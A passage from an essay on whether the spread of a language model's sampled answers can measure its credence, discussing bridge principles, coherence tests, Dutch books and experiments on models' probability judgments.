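The estimates become more accurate but less coherent. Suppose the remembered throw hit the coconut and knocked it off its stick. The estimate for hitting the coconut is 2/3, the estimate for hitting it and knocking it off is also 2/3, and the estimate for hitting it without knocking it off is 1/3. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1.

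The correction also pulls estimates towards 0.5, which would explain why people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. With an underlying probability of 0.95, eight samples and $\beta = 1$, the average estimate is 0.86. A rival theory by Costello and Watts gives the same average if people misremember 10% of their samples. The theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. Two experiments by Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions and favoured the Bayesian Sampler.

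In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) extended the idea to GPT-4 and three older or smaller models. They asked the models for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events and of their combinations, and the answers broke the rules of probability in the same directions as people's answers do. When they repeated a question five times at temperature 1, the stated probabilities varied most when their average was near 0.5, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts.

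Neither result shows that the models draw samples internally. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would break the rules in a similar way. And numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of $m$ can't have a variance above $m(1-m)$, so stated probabilities that average close to 0 or 1 can't vary much, whatever produces them. Newer models are still incoherent, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models.

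### Where the random draw happens

Icard's theory seems to suit language models well. A network's weights determine the probability of every possible answer without storing most of those probabilities, much as the room network's weights do. The whole system also produces its answers by sampling, so nobody has to infer a hidden sampling process from behaviour, as psychologists must with people.

But in a language model, the random draw takes place outside the network. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the output $Y$ as

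$$Y = D\big(P(\cdot \mid x),\, R\big)$$

where $P$ is the network's probabilities given the text $x$, $D$ is the decoding procedure and $R$ is the state of a pseudo-random number generator. If all of these stay fixed, along with the numerical details of the computation, the output is the same every time. Suppose the network gives "Graz" 0.6 and "Vienna" 0.4. The generator produces a number between 0 and 1, say 0.37, and the decoding code outputs "Graz" because 0.37 is below 0.6. The network sets the boundary at 0.6, and the generator decides on which side of it the answer falls.

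The generator's location is a weak objection on its own, because a computer simulation of the room network would also use a pseudo-random generator, and the weights would still determine how often each room appeared. Temperature is a bigger problem because it changes the sampling tendencies. Under Icard's theory, the credence would therefore belong to the network and its settings together.

The network also has no access to its alternative answers. When a researcher draws ten answers in separate conversations, each conversation contains only one answer, and a program outside the network counts them. The voting method of Wang and colleagues applies Icard's rule for answering questions to 40 samples, but it also relies on an outside program. A model can list and compare several candidates in a written chain of reasoning, which is closer to what Icard has in mind, but the candidates may not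 appear in the same proportions as its separate answers.

A defender could reply that a person who acts on one sample has no access to alternatives either. But then models should behave like such a person, accepting the €10 bet as often as they would name Graz. Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models do better. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the option to abstain, a 0.1 increase in its confidence lowered its probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the model's doubt affected its choices without any random draw.

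### Evidence of a credence or the credence itself

The claim that sampling dispersion measures credence is ambiguous. The dispersion could be evidence of a credence, as a person's hesitation is evidence of doubt, or it could be what the credence consists in. The two readings have different implications for greedy decoding, which removes the dispersion by always choosing the most probable next token. On the second reading, greedy decoding makes a model certain of every answer it gives, while on the first it only hides the model's doubt.

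Icard's theory allows an intermediate position, on which the credence is the probability the network computes and the dispersion of repeated answers is evidence of that probability. The theory allows this because a propensity can exist without being exercised, just as a loaded die is still loaded when nobody is rolling it. Similarly, a network run with greedy decoding still computes a probability of 0.6 for "Graz", even though the decoding code always picks "Graz".

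The results for GPT-4o make it hard to equate even this probability with a credence. Its raw probabilities were so extreme that Kumaran and colleagues divided its logits by 4.1 to make its confidence match its accuracy. After this correction, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, which corresponds to a raw probability of at least 99%. At temperature 1, it would therefore have given the same answer to such a question almost every time. If its credence were the frequency of that answer, the model would often have abstained while at least 99% sure.

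The instructions may explain some of this caution, since they included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". But small differences between very high probabilities still predicted when the model would abstain. We would expect this if the probabilities reflect the model's confidence on a distorted scale. In that case, they are good evidence of a credence but not equal to it.

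If dispersion is only evidence of a model's credence, it can be wrong in particular cases, and researchers can correct it for temperature or instruction tuning. If dispersion is the credence itself, changing the temperature changes the credence, and there is no separate value for these corrections to estimate.

### Whether models choose at random

Some researchers have assumed that models sample from their beliefs and used this assumption to infer what models expect before they see any evidence. In one method, researchers tell a model how many of ten coin tosses came up heads and ask it to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses. They then simulate ten tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, tell the model the result, and repeat the cycle many times. If the model draws each prediction from its updated beliefs, the predictions eventually settle into the distribution of biases the model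 expected at the start. Earlier researchers using this method concluded that models expect a coin to land always on heads or always on tails.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a model with no such expectation can produce the same result. Suppose the model always predicts the proportion it has just seen, so that three heads in ten lead to a prediction of 30 in 100. The number of heads in the simulated tosses then drifts by chance until all ten are heads or all ten are tails, after which it can't change. If the process starts with three heads, it ends at all heads 30% of the time and all tails 70% of the time. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior" because it comes from the procedure and not from the model's beliefs.

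Cui and Yu test whether a model samples from its beliefs by varying the starting number. A model that does so should reach the same distribution from any start, whereas one that repeats the observed proportion should not. At temperature 1, GPT-4o mini's results depended on the start, almost exactly as expected from simple repetition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and so did all the tested models on a second task about life expectancy. Cui and Yu conclude that the same model can choose randomly on one task and almost deterministically on another.

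The test is better at ruling out sampling than at detecting it, because a deterministic model can pass as a random one. Suppose a model always applies the Bayesian Sampler's correction with $\beta = 1$, so that three heads in ten lead to a prediction of 33 in 100. Its predictions involve no randomness, but the process never gets stuck at all heads or all tails, and the simulated tosses lead to the same distribution from any starting point. Cui and Yu acknowledge that some deterministic processes behave like this and regard it as a sign that the model has a prior. They may be right, but this behavior doesn't show that the model samples from that prior. Repeating one prompt many times would show directly how much the predictions vary.

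Later studies have done this with prompts that state a probability, like the 70–30 request to which GPT-4o always gave the likelier answer. In Yang and Zhang's *Failure to Mix* (2025), models told to answer "1" with probability 49% and "0" otherwise answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum of 2 made essentially no difference. In a more realistic task, models had to assign an ambiguous piece of genetic data to one of two genes. They correctly worked out that they should choose the first gene 40% of the time, then almost always chose the second.

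In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) found the same behaviour in newer models. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Google's Gemma 4 31B chose the likelier option in all 23,040 answers it gave without reasoning. Reasoning made another model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, more deterministic, reducing the number of times it chose the less likely option from 1,450 to 46 in 3,840 replies. Foster then gave six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3. The models could turn a stated probability into the right frequency when given a random number, but the random draws in ordinary decoding didn't produce that frequency.

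In these tasks, a model can represent a probability of 49% while its tendency to give the corresponding answer is close to zero. This counts against the view that models generally represent probabilities as sampling tendencies. It is weaker evidence about the birthplace question, because the prompts in these tasks give the probabilities outright, as the colours on the painted die do. Base models fit Icard's theory better on factual questions, since their answer frequencies often match their accuracy when they answer without reasoning.

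Foster also found that an even split can arise without randomness. In a game where both moves were equally good, Gemma 4 chose whichever move the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each move first in half of the prompts, so each move received 50% of the combined replies. Icard notes a similar problem with probability matching in groups of people, where 70% of a group may choose one option even though each person's choice is fixed. A researcher who pools a model's answers over different wordings should therefore check whether the answers also vary within each wording.

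### The comparison with betting

A defender of sampling could point out that measuring human credences also takes an outside procedure. With the one-dollar ticket on Graz, a researcher has to raise the price until the buyer refuses, and the buyer may never have thought about such a ticket before. If this procedure can reveal a credence, then using a program to draw and count a model's answers doesn't by itself show that the model has no credence.

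The difference is in what we think the procedure reveals. If someone will pay up to 60 cents for the ticket, we expect the same confidence to affect their other choices, such as whether to search the archives in Graz first or how much to spend there before trying Vienna. Behaviourists and mentalists can agree on this. If the price predicted only how the person responded to offers of tickets, we would have little reason to call it a credence.

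Some models' choices show this kind of consistency. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models required different levels of confidence before acting when the same decision was worded differently, while the strongest models mostly did not. They think even weaker models have degrees of belief, though these are not necessarily probabilities.

Other results suggest that the consistency may not extend beyond a single conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asked models for related probabilities in separate conversations and used the answers to construct Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, if a model gives Graz 60% in one conversation and Vienna 60% in another, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a one-dollar ticket on each. Together, the tickets cost $1.20 and pay at most $1. When models could see their earlier judgments, their new ones were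 consistent with them. The paper suggests that models can apply the rules of probability but don't draw their separate judgments from a shared, lasting representation.

People also contradict themselves when they have forgotten an earlier answer, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that models lack credences. Icard expects human credences to vary with context, because different questions may lead a person to set up different internal processes. If the same were true of models, a credence would belong to a model responding to a particular prompt. A 60% share of answers to the birthplace question would then indicate little about what the same model would do when the birthplace came up in another task.

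A researcher could test this by giving a model a budget to find the person's birth certificate and charging a fee for each search in Graz or Vienna. The researcher would repeat the test for many people, chosen so that the city the model names most often makes up anywhere from 50% to 100% of its direct answers. If the model spent more of its budget searching that city when the city's share of answers was higher, the share would, like the price of a ticket, measure something that also guides other choices. The share would describe only how the model answers that one question if it made no difference to how the model divided its budget.

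## From the probability of words to belief in a proposition

If a model is asked where someone was born and names Graz in 60% of its answers, 60% is the probability of certain words, whereas a credence of 0.6 is confidence in the claim that the person was born in Graz. To infer a credence from the probability of words, a researcher needs a rule for converting one into the other and a reason to trust that rule.

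### Three claims about attributing credences

Keeling and Street defend three claims. The semantic claim is that researchers who write that a model is 60% confident generally mean it literally. They write this about claims concerning films and geography, which counts against reading the phrase as shorthand for a token probability, since that would apply only to claims about which token comes next. Many researchers also want honest models that report their own confidence accurately. This makes sense only if there is a confidence to report, which counts against reading the phrase as shorthand for a useful number that someone has extracted from the model.

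The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might learned patterns in text. Classifiers can also partly separate true statements from false ones using a network's internal activity. But this could also happen if the model had desires that happened to line up with the truth, and even a belief-like state need not come in degrees. Kumaran and colleagues later addressed part of this problem by altering a quantity that does come in degrees, which changed how often the model abstained.

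The epistemic claim is that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them. A stated confidence is a random draw from several numbers the model might have given. Sampling repeated answers reduces the dependence on any one draw, but Keeling and Street knew of no mechanism that would tie the frequencies of those answers to credences. Token probabilities have a different problem because they apply to tokens rather than propositions.

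### Bridge principles

A bridge principle is a rule for deriving a model's credence from its output probabilities. Suppose we use a prompt $s_X$ to ask whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Absolutely" 0.10, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12, and irrelevant words such as "triangle" a combined 0.08.

The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of "Yes":

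$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X) = 0.60$$

This ignores "Absolutely", which affirms the proposition just as well. The additive principle therefore adds up the whole class $C_{\text{Yes}}$ of affirmative tokens:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) = 0.70$$

But the tokens that deny the proposition have a total of only 0.10. Affirmation and denial add up to 0.80, because some of the probability goes to words like "triangle". The normalised principle removes these words by dividing by the total for both classes:

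$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)} = \frac{0.70}{0.80} \approx 0.88$$

This principle leaves out "triangle" because the word expresses no attitude to the proposition, but it also leaves out "probably", which does express one. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably", because how likely a word is and how much confidence it expresses are two different scales.

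We could give each word a number and take the average. If "yes" counts as 1, "probably" as 0.75 and "no" as 0, the result is 0.79/0.92, or 0.86, close to the normalised figure. The two rules give different results when a model almost always hedges. If "probably" has a probability of 0.98 and "yes" and "no" have 0.01 each, the normalised principle gives 0.50 and the average gives about 0.75. The average looks more sensible here, but it also gives 0.75 to a model that answers "yes" three times in four and "no" otherwise. The first model almost always expresses moderate confidence, while the second never hedges. If we use the average, we assume that they have the same credence, which is the kind of assumption a bridge principle is supposed to justify.

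Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence by much the same ratio as the normalised principle, but they count whole answers, such as "I couldn't agree more". They deliberately leave out hedged and emphatic answers. A speaker should say "I'm certain" only if their credence is high, and if such answers helped to determine the credence, nobody could check independently whether they fitted it. This is a good reason to exclude them, but if a model hedges 98% of the time, its credence then depends only on the other 2% of its answers.

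A more complicated principle might handle every possible reply, but it would still have to deal with equivalent questions that produce different probabilities.

### Whether grouping by meaning escapes the objections

The group probabilities behind semantic entropy come from applying the additive principle to longer answers. A researcher adds up the probabilities of every way of saying "Graz", just as they would for every way of saying "yes" under the additive principle. Keeling and Street point out that there are infinitely many multi-token ways to affirm a proposition, so nobody could list them all. Sampling makes the task easier because a researcher who draws ten answers has to classify only those ten.

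The other objections still apply. In the birthplace example, keeping "Austria" and "I'm not sure" as groups corresponds to the additive principle, while setting them aside corresponds to the normalised one. Hedges are also still hard to place. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) makes this point with the example of "probably heads" as a prediction of a coin toss.

When a question is open rather than yes-or-no, the share of samples that answer Graz measures how often the model offers Graz, not how often it would agree that Graz is right. Asked to name any city in Austria, a model might rarely answer Graz but almost always agree that Graz is a correct answer. A share can therefore be a credence only if exactly one answer is right and the model treats the answers as mutually exclusive.

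### Text, answers and events

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about tossing it mention heads 75% of the time. Wagner and Abend distinguish three aims that a model's output probabilities might serve. With these figures, each requires a different probability of "heads":

| Aim | Best probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| Continue the text as people would | 0.75 |
| Give the answer most likely to be right | 1 |
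| Match the probability of the event | 0.60 |

Text can misrepresent events even when nobody lies. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. When a model has to predict an unseen toss, its output probabilities will match those of the event only if its estimate is correct and it gives each answer in proportion to that estimate. A model trained to give the right answer will not answer in proportion to its estimate. Wagner and Abend therefore think it is a category error to call instruction-tuned models miscalibrated on the grounds that their answer probabilities exceed their accuracy, since the two were never supposed to match.

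This is a strong argument against equating a tuned model's vote share with its credence, and it fits what reward training does in theory to a model that is right 60% of the time. It is weaker for base models. Wagner and Abend see no general reason for output probabilities to match the probabilities of events, but Nakkiran and colleagues' work on calibration gives a reason for short factual answers. Even if the argument holds, a tuned model's probabilities could still reflect its confidence on a distorted scale, as GPT-4's seemed to.

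Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability. A model that aims for accuracy should answer "heads" when asked for the outcome but "60%" when asked for the chance of heads, so aiming for accuracy no longer distorts the number. They also argue that ordinary later training can improve stated probabilities, whereas removing a bias towards "heads" from the output probabilities would require different data or a different loss. They acknowledge that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated and that listing every option with its probability is impractical for long outputs. The conference abstract, *Position: Express Your Doubts*, calls asking for stated probabilities "the only theoretically sound method". The May 2026 text makes a more cautious claim and also allows for a separately trained probability estimator.

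When a model states a probability, however, it may only be imitating a calibrated speaker. This matters to someone who wants to know the model's own credence, though not to someone who only needs the chance of heads, which is the use Wagner and Abend have in mind.

A model's stated probabilities also vary between samples, so Keeling and Street consider collecting 100 of them. If nearly all lie between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 95% is a plausible inference. The spread of these numbers indicates how far to trust that estimate, whereas a researcher who samples answers instead has to infer the credence itself from the spread.

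### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for whether something inside a network functions as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They look inside the network because they consider a model's behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Researchers can't pay a model for good bets as they can a person, and it's unclear that a model would care about money, but they can read and change every number in its network. The spread of sampled answers is not inside the network, so it can't itself be a belief by this standard, but we can still assess it against each criterion.

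Accuracy requires mostly true beliefs, or high confidence in truths, on questions where the model should know the answer. Dispersion does fairly well on this condition, because answers that agree are usually right. Its failure on popular misconceptions is not decisive, since Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy in every domain. But accuracy is weak evidence of belief, because many other properties coincide with truth on a typical test, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested classifiers that others had trained to separate true statements from false ones. On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced the classifiers' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

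Coherence requires degrees of belief to follow the rules of probability, to cover combinations of claims, and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. The shares from one batch of answers always add up to 1 because every answer goes into exactly one group, so coherence has to be tested across separate questions.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, did this with 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. An item might be a pair of sentences, with labels for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For every label, they asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. They divided the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no", which is a simple version of the normalised principle. The two results should add up to 1, but their sum averaged about 0.74, and its average distance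 from 1 was 0.293. In 196 of the 480 pairs of questions, the model rejected both the statement and its negation. When the model stated probabilities instead, the average error was 0.122. For Jev, a model trained to give probabilities for decisions, it was 0.064.

The researchers read the probabilities directly, but yes-or-no answers sampled at temperature 1 would approach the same ratios. If the normalised principle were true, Qwen would therefore often have low credence in both a claim and its negation. Trouble with the word "not" can't fully explain this, because Qwen also gave too little probability to "yes" when the question named the other two labels instead. Either its credences are incoherent or this ratio doesn't measure them. Reasoning might have helped Qwen detect the conflict, but the researchers had switched it off.

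Random draws don't seem to be the main cause of incoherence in stated probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths combined models' stated probabilities for two events into sums that should equal zero, such as

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

The sums differed from zero at temperatures 0 and 1, though slightly more at 1. The pattern fits the pull towards 0.5 in the Bayesian Sampler, because the sum above adds two probabilities and subtracts one, so a constant added to every judgement doesn't cancel out. Averaging more answers would measure this error more precisely but not remove it.

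Credences estimated from a network's internal activity are not perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier on that activity to estimate conditional beliefs and found exact coherence in at most 0.206% of cases for any model and subject. But the test allowed an error of only $10^{-8}$, so it counted very small deviations as failures. People would fail this test too, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree.

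Uniformity requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects. We can draw and count ten answers about any subject, but what the resulting dispersion indicates is much less uniform, because it depends on reasoning, tuning, answer length and the grouping rule. Herrmann and Levinstein also report weak evidence against uniformity inside networks, where the direction that separates true from false statements can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

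The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting the internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that representation. Dispersion clearly fails this test, because the count over ten separate conversations exists only in the researcher's program. The token probabilities behind it might pass. To find out, a researcher could alter the network so that the share for Graz rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and check whether the model also becomes more likely to plan a search of the archives there.

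### How sampled confidence responds to evidence

A credence should change when relevant evidence arrives. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, on science, trivia and school mathematics questions. They sampled answers at temperature 1, used GPT-4o to group them, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The table averages their results over the six combinations of models and question sets:

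| Text supplied with the question | Vote share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| A correct explanation | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The right answer, reached by a guess or faulty reasoning | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| An explanation with every sentence made false | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| The explanation for another question | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Correct explanations raised the vote share in all six cases, but with so few cases the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.069). Right answers reached by guessing or faulty reasoning raised it almost as much, so the models may partly have repeated an answer from the text.

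Kim and colleagues expected false explanations to lower confidence but found no significant change. They conclude that the models don't consistently treat such text as evidence against their beliefs. Vote share can't establish this, because it is the share of whichever answer is most common. Suppose a model names Graz as a person's birthplace 60% of the time, then reads that the person was born in Vienna and names Vienna 90% of the time. Its vote share rises from 0.6 to 0.9, although the share for Graz falls to 0.1 or less. Something like this probably happened to GPT-3.5-turbo on the mathematics problems, where false explanations doubled the vote share from 0.42 to 0.84 and cut accuracy from 12% to 3%. A model that trusted the text would behave the same way. A proper test would measure the same answer's share before and after the model reads the evidence.

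Kim and colleagues also varied how reliable the evidence was, for example by attributing the same answer to a respected source or to an anonymous post. The vote share was higher on average with the more reliable version (p = 0.038). In a third model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, it was slightly lower in three of the four comparisons. Vote shares of around 0.95 have little room to rise, so questions with lower vote shares would have tested the effect of reliability better.

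### Whether rational norms apply

Incoherence counts against a model's rationality only if the model ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a person with contradictory beliefs, who violates norms of rationality, with a toaster, which isn't subject to them. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a base model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. That text contains contradictions, so a good base model may reproduce them. On this view, base models generally have no beliefs, and norms of coherence don't apply to them.

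Training for truthfulness can change the function of a model's internal states. Hofweber and colleagues think that models trained for truthfulness, or on text selected for being true, may have beliefs that ought to be coherent. Their argument uses the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between credences and truth values, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.37 in a claim and 0.37 in its negation. The total, 0.74, matches the average in the Qwen experiment. One of the two is true, so the score is $0.63^2 + 0.37^2$, or 0.53. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.50 whichever was true. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better score whatever the facts are, so a model that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

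Herrmann and Levinstein would resist the conclusion about base models because they argue that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people track the truth in many domains, and a network might track the truth too because this helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept that a base model represents the world accurately and still deny that its representations are beliefs, since their argument concerns what the representations are supposed to do.

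If Hofweber and colleagues are right, dispersion is an awkward measure of credence. Answer frequencies match accuracy best in base models, which on their view generally have no beliefs. The models that more plausibly have beliefs have had the kind of training that often makes their answers too uniform.

It is also hard to tell whether an inconsistency in a tuned model is a failure of rationality, because the model may have learned it correctly from inconsistent text before anyone trained it to be truthful. Hofweber and colleagues describe related work in which they try to separate the two explanations by training models from scratch on partly synthetic text with a known amount of inconsistency. The models' probabilities appear to track that amount, but attempts to revise what the models have learned fall far short of ideal Bayesian updating.

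They don't think models are yet under a norm to update their credences on evidence, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model that doesn't perceive the world. If they are right, the models Kim and colleagues tested didn't violate any norm. But people also learn from written reports, and a passage in a prompt seems to play a similar role. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability and coherence in a model's beliefs within one conversation.

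### Credence or error predictor

The best argument for attributing credences from dispersion applies only to a base model, sampled at temperature 1, answering a question with one short right answer. Under these conditions, the share of answers that name Graz corresponds to a definite proposition and tends to match the model's accuracy. The reasons for this match also suggest that the network can easily learn to compute the share of its leading answer before writing. Separate experiments on tuned models show that altering an internal measure of confidence changes whether a model abstains. People's credences are also somewhat incoherent, and researchers have to infer them from bets and statements that other things influence. On this view, answer frequencies measure credence only in certain conditions, and their failure elsewhere is a reason to correct them or stop using them there, but not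 to deny that models have credences.

A critic can reply that we know a thermometer works because other signs of heat agree with it. Different measures of a model's confidence agree only loosely, and the network's ability to compute a share may only be an ability to forecast its own words. Dispersion can also be useful without measuring a credence. For example, the spread of a small model's answers can help predict a larger model's errors. Someone deciding which answers to check needs a score that ranks errors well, whether or not the model believes anything. Calling the score a credence adds a claim about how the model will bet, plan and respond to evidence, and most studies of dispersion don't test that claim.

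A researcher could separate the two views by collecting questions about popular misconceptions on which the model's most common answer is false and makes up anywhere from 50% to 100% of its sampled answers. Since all these common answers are wrong, their shares can't predict which of them are errors. If the share measures credence, the model should still accept worse odds on the false answers it gives more often.
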